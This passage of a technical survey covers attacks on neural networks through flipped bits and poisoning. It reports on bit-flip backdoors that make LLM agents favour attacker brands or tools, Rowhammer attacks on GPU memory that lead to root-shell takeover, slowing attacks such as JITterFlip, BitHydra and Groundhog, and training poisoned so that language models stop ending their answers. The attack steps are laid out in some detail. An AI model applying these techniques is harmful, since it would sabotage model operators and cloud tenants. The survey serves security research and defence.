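An agent gives an attacker more places to interfere, because it produces intermediate results and chooses tools before it gives a final answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*. In the first, a word in the user's request, such as "sneakers", makes a shopping agent recommend a particular brand. In the second, the trigger appears in an intermediate result, such as a list of products returned by a search. In the third, the trigger makes the agent use the attacker's preferred tool, such as a particular shopping platform, without changing the final answer. The triggers are ordinary words, so users set off the attack without knowing it.

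The search rewards flips that produce the desired output when the trigger is present and increase the model's attention to the trigger, and it penalises changes to other outputs. In each round, it takes the 50 weights with the largest gradients, tries flipping every bit of each one and keeps the best flip. All the models had 8-bit weights, and the attacker could flip up to 50 bits.

The table gives the range over six models for each attack. The last column shows how often the attacked agent gave the same final answer as the original agent. It covers only requests without the trigger for the first two attacks, and all requests for the third.

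| Attack | Success when the trigger is present | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| Trigger in an intermediate result | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Choice of tool | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

The second attack is much less reliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the input, which reduces the trigger's influence. On one model, the input was more than seven times as long as the user's request. The attack also changed up to a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same.

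The attack on tool choice could go unnoticed the longest because the user still gets the right recommendation. To detect the attack, someone would have to check which services the agent had contacted.

Three older attacks that the researchers adapted from image classifiers mostly did worse. The comparison put them at a disadvantage, though, because those attacks normally involve designing the trigger and the bit flips together, which isn't possible if the trigger has to be a word that users happen to type.

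### Edited weights and real memory

Most of these results come from changing stored numbers in software. Rakin and colleagues simulated their flips, and neither Almalky and colleagues nor Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a test on faulty memory. The table's scores for AttentionBreaker and SBFA aren't linked to any particular memory chip, so they are best read as results of editing weights in software.

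An attacker who edits a file can flip any bit, but one using Rowhammer can flip only vulnerable cells, and only in the direction each cell allows (0 to 1 or 1 to 0). Yao and colleagues accounted for this in their search by checking, for each candidate bit, whether the victim's memory had a page with a vulnerable cell at the right position that flipped in the right direction. If it had none, they moved on to the next candidate.

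TFL reports flipping bits with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with two 4-gigabyte modules of DDR3, an older type of memory. It found about 5.5 million vulnerable cells, split almost evenly between those that flip from 0 to 1 and those that flip from 1 to 0. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bit positions, so each position has, on average, about 84 suitable cells for each direction. It should therefore be easy to find places for a handful of chosen bits on that machine.

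But they don't report separate results for the hardware attack. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, twice the computer's memory, so even the smaller models could not have fit in that format.

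## Rowhammer on real machines: DeepHammer and GPUHammer

Researchers have used Rowhammer to attack neural networks while they run, both in a computer's main memory and in a graphics card's memory. In 2020, Yao and colleagues used DeepHammer to reduce 12 networks with 8-bit weights to roughly random guessing by flipping between 2 and 24 bits in each. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1% with a single bit flip on an Nvidia card. Later attacks on the same kind of card took over the whole computer.

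### What a real attack adds to a simulated one

Even the 2019 simulations by Hong and colleagues, which used flips recorded on real chips, took most of the attack for granted. On a real machine the attacker has to

1. find weak cells, by hammering rows in the attacker's own memory and noting which bits change, in which direction and how reliably;
2. get the victim's data stored on a weak cell, usually by releasing that piece of memory just before the victim's program asks for some;
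3. activate the neighbouring rows often enough to flip the bit before the next refresh restores its charge;
4. avoid flipping other bits that would crash the program or weaken the attack.

The first step doesn't affect other users, since the attacker only damages their own data. The second step works because many memory managers reuse recently freed memory first.

In the third step, the attacker must activate rows enough times to flip a bit in a neighbouring row before that row is refreshed. DDR3 and DDR4, two generations of main memory, refresh each row about every 64 milliseconds. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite measurements in which the number of activations needed for a flip fell from 139,000 on DDR3 to about 10,000 on DDR4, which makes the attack easier. Manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh, a defence inside the memory chip that checks for rows with suspiciously many activations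 and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers get around it by activating decoy rows as well.

Attacks that need several bit flips are much harder than attacks that need one. If each flip works 95% of the time, an attack that needs 20 works only 36% of the time. When two target bits lie in the same 4-kilobyte page of memory, a suitable page is also harder to find. If one page in a thousand has a suitable weak cell at a given position, only about one in a million has suitable cells at both.

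### DeepHammer

This difficulty matters for quantised networks because a single flip rarely does much. Yao and colleagues found that one random flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. They therefore had to flip every bit in a chosen chain, on a machine where chance determined which weak cells were available.

DeepHammer's search skips bits that the machine's memory can't flip and prefers bits that could be flipped in many of its pages. Being selective is easier because many different chains of bit flips can ruin the same network.

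DeepHammer puts the weights in place using a short list that Linux keeps of recently freed pages. Linux gives the most recently freed page to the next program that requests memory. According to Yao and colleagues, this moved pages about ten times as fast as the method in the 2019 study. Speed matters because the flips are generally lost when the memory is reset or the computer restarts, and other researchers had needed days to cause a single flip in a victim's memory.

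Flipping bits beyond the chosen chain made the attack less damaging, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the chosen errors reinforce one another and an extra one partly cancels them. Whether a cell flips depends on the data stored around it, so DeepHammer fills the neighbouring rows with a pattern that disturbs the target bits but not the others.

Restarting the computer can also make the attacker's list of weak cells out of date, because many computers scramble stored data with a pattern that changes at each restart. A cell that used to flip from 0 to 1 may then flip from 1 to 0. The weak cells stay in the same places, however, so a quick check corrects the list.

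The 12 networks recognised images or speech, and the researchers used four data sets. Flipping the bits took a few minutes, not counting the time the attacker spends beforehand finding the weak cells and choosing the chain. Yao and colleagues also evaluated the attack on memory configurations that varied widely in how easily their bits flipped, and it worked on most of them.

DeepHammer needs no special privileges, but the attacker has to run a program on the victim's computer, know the weights, and have read access to the weight file. If the model is private and only its owner can read the file, the attacker would first need a leak.

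### GPUHammer: eight flips on a graphics card

Most large networks run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards.

Graphics memory is harder to hammer than a computer's main memory. Nvidia does not reveal which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, so GPUHammer inferred this from response times. Reading two rows in the same bank, a block of memory that operates independently, takes slightly longer than reading rows in different banks, because the bank must close one row before it opens the other.

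The memory also responds slowly and refreshes quickly. The researchers measured a refresh period of 23 milliseconds on the A6000, and found that a row needed at least 12,300 activations within that period to cause a flip. A single thread (one sequence of instructions) can make about 106,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, which is only about 5,000 per row when spread over 20 rows, including decoys. But a graphics card can run thousands of threads at once, and by using many of them the researchers reached about 16,000 activations per row with 24 rows.

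GPUHammer scanned four banks of a graphics card's memory, at 30 hours per bank, and found eight cells that flipped, at least one in each bank. Six flipped from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The four banks hold 512 megabytes, about 1% of the card's memory. At the same rate, the whole card would have roughly 770 weak cells, and finding them all would take more than a year.

The researchers attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. They tested four of the memory cells that flip from 0 to 1. Two of these cells held the highest exponent bit of a weight. The other two held mantissa bits, and flipping them had almost no effect. The table shows one cell of each kind.

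| Network | Accuracy before | After a flip in the highest exponent bit | After a flip in the mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

After the bit flip in the exponent, the networks do no better than guessing. The accuracy drop of 56% to 80% reported in the paper is in percentage points, and every network lost more than 99% of its original accuracy.

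Each of these results needed only one bit flip but usually took more than one attempt. The researchers placed the weights at up to 50 random distances from the weak cell and reported the worst outcome for each network. The average RAD over the five networks was 0.2 after two attempts, which may mean that one of the five had collapsed, and exceeded 0.99 after eight. A real attacker would presumably have to wait for the victim to reload the weights before each new attempt.

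The attack failed on the same networks with 32-bit weights. The memory manager moves data in steps of 256 bytes, so a given weak cell always lines up with the same bit of a 16-bit or 32-bit weight, wherever the attacker shifts the model. None of the eight cells lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. The researchers point out that scanning more banks would probably have found one that did, so the failure doesn't show that 32-bit weights are safe.

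### Sharing the card and paying for error correction

GPUHammer works only if the attacker and the victim have data in the same memory bank at the same time. This can happen when a cloud company rents one GPU to several customers and uses time-slicing, which lets their programs take turns. The victim's weights stay in memory while the attacker's program runs. In the schedulers that the researchers describe, a turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, which is enough for about ten refresh periods.

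The victim also used RAPIDS, a memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately. Nvidia's standard method waits longer to reuse it, and the researchers did not try the attack with that method. Two other ways of renting out a card prevent the attack on another customer's model. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer separate memory channels, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing reserves whole cards for one customer.

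The A6000 also supports error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit. ECC would have corrected all eight flips, but the researchers had switched it off. In their tests, switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and reduced memory bandwidth, the rate at which the card can read and write data, by up to 12%. The extra bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. To make up for the slowdown, a company that needs 100 cards would need up to about 110. That is a considerable expense, though modest compared with the loss from a ruined model.

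Lin, Qu and Saileshwar told Nvidia about the flaw in January 2025. On their project page, they write that Nvidia confirmed it and recommended switching on ECC. Nvidia published a security notice in July 2025. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two unnamed cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC still off by default.

### From corrupted data to control of the machine

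Three groups went further in 2026 by attacking page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the memory addresses a program uses into physical locations. Nvidia cards keep their page tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can reach them.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 5, or 0101 in binary. If the highest of these four bits flips, the entry points to page 13 (1101) instead. If page 13 holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and make it point anywhere. A single flip then gives the attacker access to the card's entire memory, including other customers' data.

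The hard part is placing page tables both on the weak cell and at the corrupted entry's destination. Lin, Yan and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's driver, the program on the CPU that manages the card, chooses where to put them. They then used this access to extract secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and weights from a language model. They also changed a single branch, an instruction that decides what a program does next, in the library that Nvidia cards use for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of image classifiers from up to 80% to zero. Checking the weights would not reveal such an attack, because the weights are still correct.

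Page table entries also record whether a page is on the card or in the computer's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge, from two other groups, change this setting so that a program on the card can read and write the computer's main memory. *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that GeForge used an RTX 3060 consumer card to open a root shell, a command window with unrestricted rights over the computer.

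Both attacks fail if the computer uses its input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of main memory that a device may access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in computers' startup settings. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the card must still be able to write to some memory that it shares with its driver, and the driver relies on the data there being correct. By corrupting that data, the attacker makes the driver write where it shouldn't and obtains a root shell.

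*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of bit flips from different attacks on the A6000. The figures for earlier attacks come from the original papers, and all counts are for cards with ECC off. The last column lists the protections that would stop each attack.

| Attack | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved | Protection that must be off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
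| GPUHammer | 2.0 | 16 | Ruined networks | ECC |
| GeForge | 2.2 | 18 | Control of the computer | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | 45 | Control of the computer | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | 758 | Control of the computer | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | 114,488 | Control of the computer | None, with a rare type of error |

The GPUHammer paper reports eight bit flips. Readers may also see a figure of 1,171 given for GPUHammer, but Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) attributes it to GeForge on the RTX 3060.

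More flips make an attack faster as well as more likely to succeed. To take control of the computer, the attacker needs a flip in one of the 25 bits that hold the page number. On the A6000, finding one and completing the attack took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's hammering method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. The older method hammered decoy rows as much as the rows that do the damage, while GPUThor concentrates on the damaging rows and activates them 6.6 times as intensively.

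It also exposes 32-bit models, which were protected from GPUHammer only by luck. If 114,488 weak cells per gigabyte are spread evenly over the bits of 32-bit weights, about 3,600 of them fall on a highest exponent bit, although some of these flip only from 1 to 0.

GPUThor also took control of an A6000 with ECC on, after four days of preparation. The paper describes this only for the A6000, although The Next Web's article *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* claims that it worked on four types of card. The researchers rented the other three, and the cloud provider didn't let them switch on ECC.

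After the GPUBreach team reported its findings in November 2025, Nvidia said it might update its notice. Google paid the team a $600 reward. The Next Web reports that Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, after GPUThor. Nvidia now advises operators to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors, and restrict untrusted programs.

### JITterFlip: one flip in the code that serves a model

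A bit flip in a computer's main memory could disrupt a model running on the graphics card, even if the card's own memory were safe. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack the CPU code that controls what the card computes.

Many services speed up language models with just-in-time compilation, which translates a model's operations into machine code while the service is running and stores the code for reuse. Before each step, the CPU checks whether any stored code suits the current request, then sends the work to the graphics card. vLLM, the serving program used in several of the attacks on output length, compiles models this way by default.

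These checks are branches, and flipping a single bit can turn "continue if the condition holds" into "continue if it doesn't". A flip in a check on stored versions can make the server reject a version that would have worked and take a much slower route to the same answer. A flip in the code that sends work to the card can make it skip necessary computations, so the model produces gibberish.

The relevant parts of the compiler code contain 36,861 branches. The researchers ranked these automatically for each kind of damage and examined the top 20 on each list. Five of the branches corrupted the output and ten slowed the model down. Several worked on more than one model because different models use the same serving code. The attacker therefore needs to know the software but not the model's weights or structure.

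With real Rowhammer flips, the slowing attack multiplied the response time of four language models by 97 to 125 without changing their answers. An answer that normally takes 5 seconds would take about 8 to 10 minutes. A slowdown this large may mean that the server kept repeating its preparations rather than just running less efficient code. The other attack raised perplexity by a factor of up to 7.2 million.

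An earlier attack, FrameFlip, flipped bits in a CPU library for matrix arithmetic, which also made it independent of the model, but it could only corrupt the results. JITterFlip's answers are slow but correct, so checks on the weights or the output don't detect the attack. It bypassed two recent defences of this kind, FaR and LM-Fix. An operator who monitors response times would notice the slowdown immediately, but might suspect the workload before a flipped bit.

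### Which memory has proved vulnerable

GPUThor flipped bits on all four Nvidia Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory that Lin, Qu and colleagues list: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A5000 had the most flips, about 378,000 per gigabyte. The GDDRHammer team examined 25 GDDR6 cards, and the researchers' page *GPU Memory Exploits* calls bit flips "widespread in GPU memory". But GPUHammer found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, and GPUThor found none on the newer GDDR6 cards or the GDDR6X cards that its developers tried.

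The accelerators in large AI data centres mostly use a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips. No published attack in this series has flipped a bit on such an accelerator. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on the HBM cards it tested. The H100 and B100 use the later HBM3 and HBM3e, which have error correction inside the memory chips. GPUHammer's project page says that the H100 is not currently affected, but it bases this on the error correction and describes no test.

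These results do not show that HBM is immune. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips on a special test board flipped after about 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000 needs. The A100 may need more activations, have a better defence inside its memory, or correct single flips before anyone sees them. The Next Web mentions a claim that attackers could also take over computers through the A100. The GPUThor paper argues only that this could happen if attackers caused certain triple flips, which the A100's error correction would miss. Nobody has yet caused one on an A100.

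Data-centre computers also have ordinary main memory, and researchers have flipped bits in DDR4 and some DDR5. An attack such as JITterFlip needs only that main memory, whatever type of memory the accelerator uses.

In all of these studies, the researchers set up the victims themselves, although they rented some of the cards from cloud companies. The lack of known attacks on unsuspecting victims is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a card without ECC keeps no record of flipped bits, and reloading the model removes the damage. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and The Next Web reports that GPUThor's will follow on 15 November 2026.

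## Models altered to run slowly: poisoned training, edited weights and bit flips

JITterFlip slowed language models through the code that serves them. An attacker can also change a model's weights so that ordinary inputs take more energy or time. Poisoned training raised the estimated energy use of an image classifier by up to 57%. In ten language models, one to four bit flips made at least 90% of answers reach the length limit.

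### Training a network to avoid zeros

Sponge images achieve little because the attacker can't change the weights and can only look for pictures that produce fewer zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* moves the attack to the training process. In its main scenario, a company pays a contractor to train a network. The contractor returns one that passes the company's accuracy tests but uses more energy on every picture when run on a chip that skips zeros.

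Ordinary training adjusts the weights w to minimise the loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Sponge poisoning minimises

Σ L(x, y, w) − λ × Σ E(x, w)

The first sum runs over all training pictures x with their labels y, and the second only over the share the attacker controls. E estimates how many activations are non-zero, and λ sets how heavily the attacker weighs energy against accuracy.

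The original sponge attack on images rewarded large activations rather than non-zero ones. The new term E adds up

a² ÷ (a² + σ)

for every activation a, where σ is a tiny constant. This is 0 for a zero and almost 1 for any activation well away from zero. With σ = 0.0001, the list (3, 4, 0) scores 2 and (1, 1, 1) scores 3, as a count should. An exact count would be useless for training because it jumps from 0 to 1 and so gives no gradient to follow. If σ is too small, the estimate has the same problem.

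The researchers also tried poisoning with the old objective. Energy never rose by more than 1%, and on one network it fell by a quarter while accuracy dropped from 77% to between 19% and 27%.

The attacker uses the new objective to update the weights for the pictures they control, and all other pictures get the normal update. The attacker doesn't have to alter any pictures. Controlling 5% of the updates worked about as well as controlling 15%, which makes the attack relevant to federated learning, where many participants each contribute some of the updates. But the attacker must interfere with the updates, so adding bad pictures to someone else's data set isn't enough.

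The table shows the results with 15% of the updates. "Energy share" is the energy a network uses with zero-skipping divided by the energy it would use without it. The last column shows this share after an attempted repair.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy share, clean | Energy share, poisoned | Energy factor | Energy share, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
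| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 74.9% | 92.2% | 1.23 | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 89.4% | 1.30 | 71.3% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 76.7% | 96.7% | 1.26 | 85.8% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 70.8% | 95.6% | 1.35 | 91.2% |
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 67.3% | 97.8% | 1.46 | 56.4% |
| Faces | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 62.7% | 98.4% | 1.57 | 55.5% |

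On the face pictures, the attack removes nearly all of the savings. For VGG-16, it reaches a factor of 1.57, and the highest possible is 1 ÷ 0.627 = 1.59.

All these figures are estimates from the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote.

A victim who measures energy would struggle to tell that something is wrong. The clean networks range from 63% to 77%, and the victim can't know the normal value without training a clean network. If the victim sets a maximum in advance, the attacker can lower λ to stay below it.

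Reversing the sign of the energy term and continuing training repaired the face networks, which ended up using less energy than the clean ones and lost at most one percentage point of accuracy. VGG-16 for traffic signs stayed at 91% and lost almost three points of accuracy. A thorough repair takes about as much computation as training a new network, which a company that outsourced training to save money may not be able to afford.

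### Poisoned networks on phones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested the attack on real phones instead of in a simulator. They poisoned two versions of MobileNet and ran them on chips of different generations. They report a significant increase in energy use, and suggest that newer chips with AI accelerators may be more vulnerable than older chips without them. This makes sense because the attack can only remove savings that the chip would otherwise make.

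Samsung's Exynos 9820 has been cited as evidence that phone chips rely on zeros to save energy. Its AI processor performs 3.6 trillion operations per joule when none of a network's weights are zero and 11.5 trillion when 75% are. But sponge poisoning reduces the number of activations that are zero, not the number of weights, so these figures don't measure how much extra energy the attack would use on that chip.

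### SkipSponge: raising the biases

An attacker who obtains a trained network can alter it without retraining it. *The SkipSponge Attack* (2024), by te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, edits the network's biases, the offsets that a layer adds to its sums before ReLU. A higher bias pushes more sums above zero, so ReLU outputs fewer zeros.

Suppose a neuron's sums follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of them are positive. If the attacker raises the bias by 0.5, this becomes 31%, and if they raise it by 1, it becomes 50%. The attack applies this idea in five steps:

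1. The attacker finds the layers that produce zeros, mainly ReLU layers.
2. The attacker selects the layers directly before them, whose biases determine how many zeros appear.
3. The attacker runs a few samples through the network and records the values each bias feeds into.
4. The attacker calculates the average and standard deviation for each bias, and ranks the biases in each layer from the most negative average upwards.
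5. The attacker raises each bias in small steps, and undoes a step if it costs too much accuracy or lowers energy use.

The attack starts with the first suitable layer because early layers usually have the most activations and because changing a layer affects every layer after it.

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested three image classifiers and four networks that generate or reconstruct images. Energy use rose by up to 13%, again in Shumailov and colleagues' simulator. That is far below the 57% increase from sponge poisoning, although that was measured on different networks and data. If a device used all its energy to run the network, a 10-hour battery would last 8.8 hours with the 13% increase and 6.4 hours with the 57% increase.

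SkipSponge needs much less access than sponge poisoning. The attacker needs only the weights and at most 1% of the data, so they could download a public model, edit it and upload it for others to use. SkipSponge also changes the network less. In a user study, participants judged its images closer to the originals than those from sponge poisoning in 87% of cases.

### Teaching a language model not to stop

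Poisoning an image classifier can at most cancel the savings from skipping zeros. It can do more damage to a language model, which keeps generating text until it produces an end-of-sequence token. The model learns when to produce this token from training examples, which normally end with it. In denial-of-service poisoning, an attacker adds examples with very long or repetitive answers that lack the token, and the model learns to keep generating text.

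The attacker only has to influence the training text, not the weight updates. This attack is easier than sponge poisoning if a company fine-tunes its model on text from customers or the web. If all the poisoned examples contain a particular phrase, the model may learn to produce overlong answers only when a request includes that phrase, and tests with ordinary questions would miss the problem.

### Letting more boxes into NMS

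An attacker can also flood NMS with candidate boxes by changing the detector instead of the picture. In principle, a single bit flip could be enough. If the second-highest exponent bit flips in a confidence threshold of 0.25 stored as a 32-bit float, the threshold falls to about 10^−20 and practically every candidate box passes.

Sistla and colleagues' attack uses 31 bit flips, and they report delays of up to 71.6 milliseconds and slowdowns of up to 20.4 times. The longest delay exceeds the 30-millisecond limit that Xia and colleagues use for highly automated driving, but not the 100 to 500 milliseconds assumed in EVADE. The detector's maximum number of candidates limits the damage, as it does with phantom boxes, but the attacker doesn't have to get a pattern in front of the camera.

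### BitHydra: making the end unlikely

In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) use bit flips to keep a language model from ending its answers. The model's last layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's row by the final activations and sums the products. It then converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities.

BitHydra changes only the row of the end-of-sequence token. It looks for the flips that minimise

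p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

where p_i is the probability of that token at step i of the answer.

For example, suppose the weights are 8-bit integers with a scale factor of 0.001. Flipping the top bit of one positive weight lowers it by 128 × 0.001 = 0.128. If the activation at that position is usually about 50, the end-of-sequence token's score falls by 6.4, which divides the odds of stopping by e^6.4, or about 600.

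The other tokens keep their scores, so their probabilities stay in proportion and the text remains fluent. For example, if the model would have stopped with a probability of 50%, written "and" with 30% and "but" with 20%, it now writes "and" with about 60% and "but" with about 40%. By contrast, when Yan and colleagues flipped bits throughout the model in early trials, the calculations often produced NaN or the model output garbled symbols.

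For each flip, the search treats the bits in the row as continuous values between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to find which ones matter. It then tries the best candidates on the model and keeps the one that produces the longest answers. This takes about two hours per flip on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A simpler search that goes by the largest gradients needed 3 to 26 flips for similar results.

The table shows the average answer to 100 ordinary instructions, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

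| Model | Parameters | Flips | Tokens before | Tokens after | Answers that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 1 | 1,117 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 billion | 1 | 206 | 2,009 | 98% |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 billion | 2 | 254 | 1,991 | 97% |
| Samantha | 7 billion | 3 | 243 | 1,944 | 93% |
| Vicuna | 7 billion | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 2 | 250 | 2,033 | 99% |
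| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 2 | 385 | 2,011 | 98% |

The amplification factor is only 1.8 for the first model, which writes long answers anyway, and between 5 and 10 for the others.

In the same study, Engorgio prompts reached the limit less often than BitHydra did: 89% of the time compared with 98% on Llama-2-7B, 48% compared with 93% on Samantha, and 10% compared with 90% on Vicuna.

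The altered models can still end an answer before the length limit. The main results hold when the model nearly always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, where the model picks each token with its predicted probability, only 71% of Llama-3's answers reached the limit. A constant stopping probability of about 1 in 6,000 per token would produce this result.

Yan and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the text scores almost as well as before on grammar and somewhat lower on readability, but neither test penalises repetition. When asked for the capital of France, the altered Llama-3 answers correctly, then repeats the same few sentences praising Paris until it reaches the output limit. Vicuna, asked for countries in the western hemisphere, lists more than 100 entries, many of them several times. Users would notice such repetition at once. Some answers also revealed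 hidden instructions from the operator, which is a different kind of harm.

The study assumes the attacker flips the bits with Rowhammer, and its figures measure the effects of the altered weights. Even an attacker who needs only one flip has to hit the right bit. The row for the end-of-sequence token in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, or 32,768 bits, and only some are useful. An attacker targeting the floating-point version of AlexNet has almost 29 million suitable bits to choose from.

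### Groundhog: steering tokens away from the experts that end an answer

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* attacks the router of mixture-of-experts models. Its premise is that a few experts are responsible for ending an answer. For each expert, the researchers calculate

share of final tokens it processes − share of other tokens it processes

An expert that the router chooses for 90% of end-of-sequence tokens but only 10% of other tokens scores 0.8.

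The attack then selects experts in one of two ways. The global method takes the experts with the highest scores in the whole model. The local method switches off the top few experts in one layer at a time and targets those in the layer where this lengthens answers most. The attacker flips about three bits per expert in the router's weights, so that the router selects that expert less often. To avoid running the whole model for each candidate bit, the researchers save the router's inputs once and recalculate only its choices. The search takes about 16 seconds per expert.

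The average increase in output of 5,912% given in the abstract comes from switching experts off by hand, not from bit flips. It covers 16 results with the local method, from four models and four tasks. Two of those results account for 70% of the total, and the median is about 2,000%.

Averaging the individual percentage increases also inflates the figures, as in the attack on video models. For Phi-3.5 on a news-classification task, this average was about 29,900% with 16 experts switched off. In another test with the same number switched off, the average answer grew from 47 to 497 tokens, an increase of 946%.

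The next table gives the results of actual bit flips for classifying news articles and film reviews, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The length factors are averages over individual answers.

| Model | Experts attacked | News, length factor | News, accuracy before and after | Reviews, length factor | Reviews, accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 3.0 | 84%, 84% | 2.1 | 81%, 89% |
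| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 26 | 84%, 80% | 51 | 81%, 92% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 6.3 | 86%, 80% | 1.4 | 86%, 83% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2.3 | 86%, 75% | 1.2 | 86%, 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 385 | 81%, 38% | 874 | 92%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 465 | 81%, 16% | 445 | 92%, 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 1.2 | 80%, 80% | 1.2 | 94%, 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 6.6 | 80%, 79% | 5.7 | 94%, 88% |

The best result is for Mixtral with 37 experts and about 111 flips, which made answers many times longer and left them mostly correct. The factors for DeepSeek-V2-Lite are far larger, but they come from a ruined model. The paper's text gives a maximum of 87 times, but its table shows an increase of 87,300%, or a factor of 874, so the text is probably missing a digit. Within 1,024 tokens, an answer can become 874 times as long only if it is normally about one token long.

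BitHydra made the same DeepSeek model reach the limit on 98% of prompts with two flips, so an attacker doesn't need to target the router to slow a mixture-of-experts model. The two studies used different prompts and limits, but the difference in the number of flips is large.

On GPT-OSS, flipping bits and switching experts off by hand gave results that were identical to the last digit. This could happen if the flips exclude the experts completely. GPT-OSS adds a fixed bias to each expert's score, so changing one bias affects every token. On Phi-3.5, the flips had much less effect than switching experts off.

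The paper explains that the "infinite" loops in its title are loops that use up the token budget. About 30% of Phi-3.5's answers to film reviews still ended normally with 16 of its experts under attack, at every token limit tested from 512 to 4,096.

The researchers also tested a coding agent and the reasoning of two models, but only by switching experts off. The agent, Qwen3-Coder, wrote about six times as many tokens while planning and used up its 25 steps on each of the ten tasks. Its plans often degenerated into strings of numbers. For the reasoning models, they targeted the token that ends the thinking phase. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 4.7 to 14 times as long and Qwen3's 3.0 to 3.7 times with the global method.

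According to the paper, nobody has carried out the whole attack on live hardware. JITterFlip, by contrast, used real Rowhammer flips to slow its models.

### Altered models compared with costly inputs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts | Who gets slow answers | What an input filter can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly prompt | An account | One request | The attacker, and others if the server runs short of memory | The prompt |
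| Planted document | A page that an assistant will retrieve | As long as assistants retrieve it | People whose questions lead to the page | The document |
| Poisoned training | Influence on training data or weight updates | Until the operator replaces the model | All users, or those who use a trigger | Ordinary requests |
| Edited weights | The model file | Until the operator replaces the file | All users | Ordinary requests |
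| Bit flips in memory | The weights, and a program on the same machine | Until a clean reload | All users of that copy | Ordinary requests |

Yan and colleagues argue that attacks through inputs mainly harm the attacker, who pays for the long answers. This is true when the attacker sends prompts from a paid account, but not when the attacker plants documents, as in OverThink.

Restarting the program doesn't always remove a flipped bit. Operating systems keep recently used files in memory, and a restarted program may load the weights from this copy instead of the disk. If the attacker damaged the copy, the reloaded model has the same fault. The Groundhog paper suggests attacking large services that run a model on several graphics cards this way, because all the cards may load their weights from one damaged copy.

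An input filter can't detect a fault in the model, but an operator can still monitor the output. After BitHydra flips a single bit, Llama-3's average answer grows from 260 tokens to 2,048 for all users at once. A network that has used 13% too much energy since it was delivered is much harder to spot, because the operator has never seen it run normally.

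## Defences that limit how much work an input can cause

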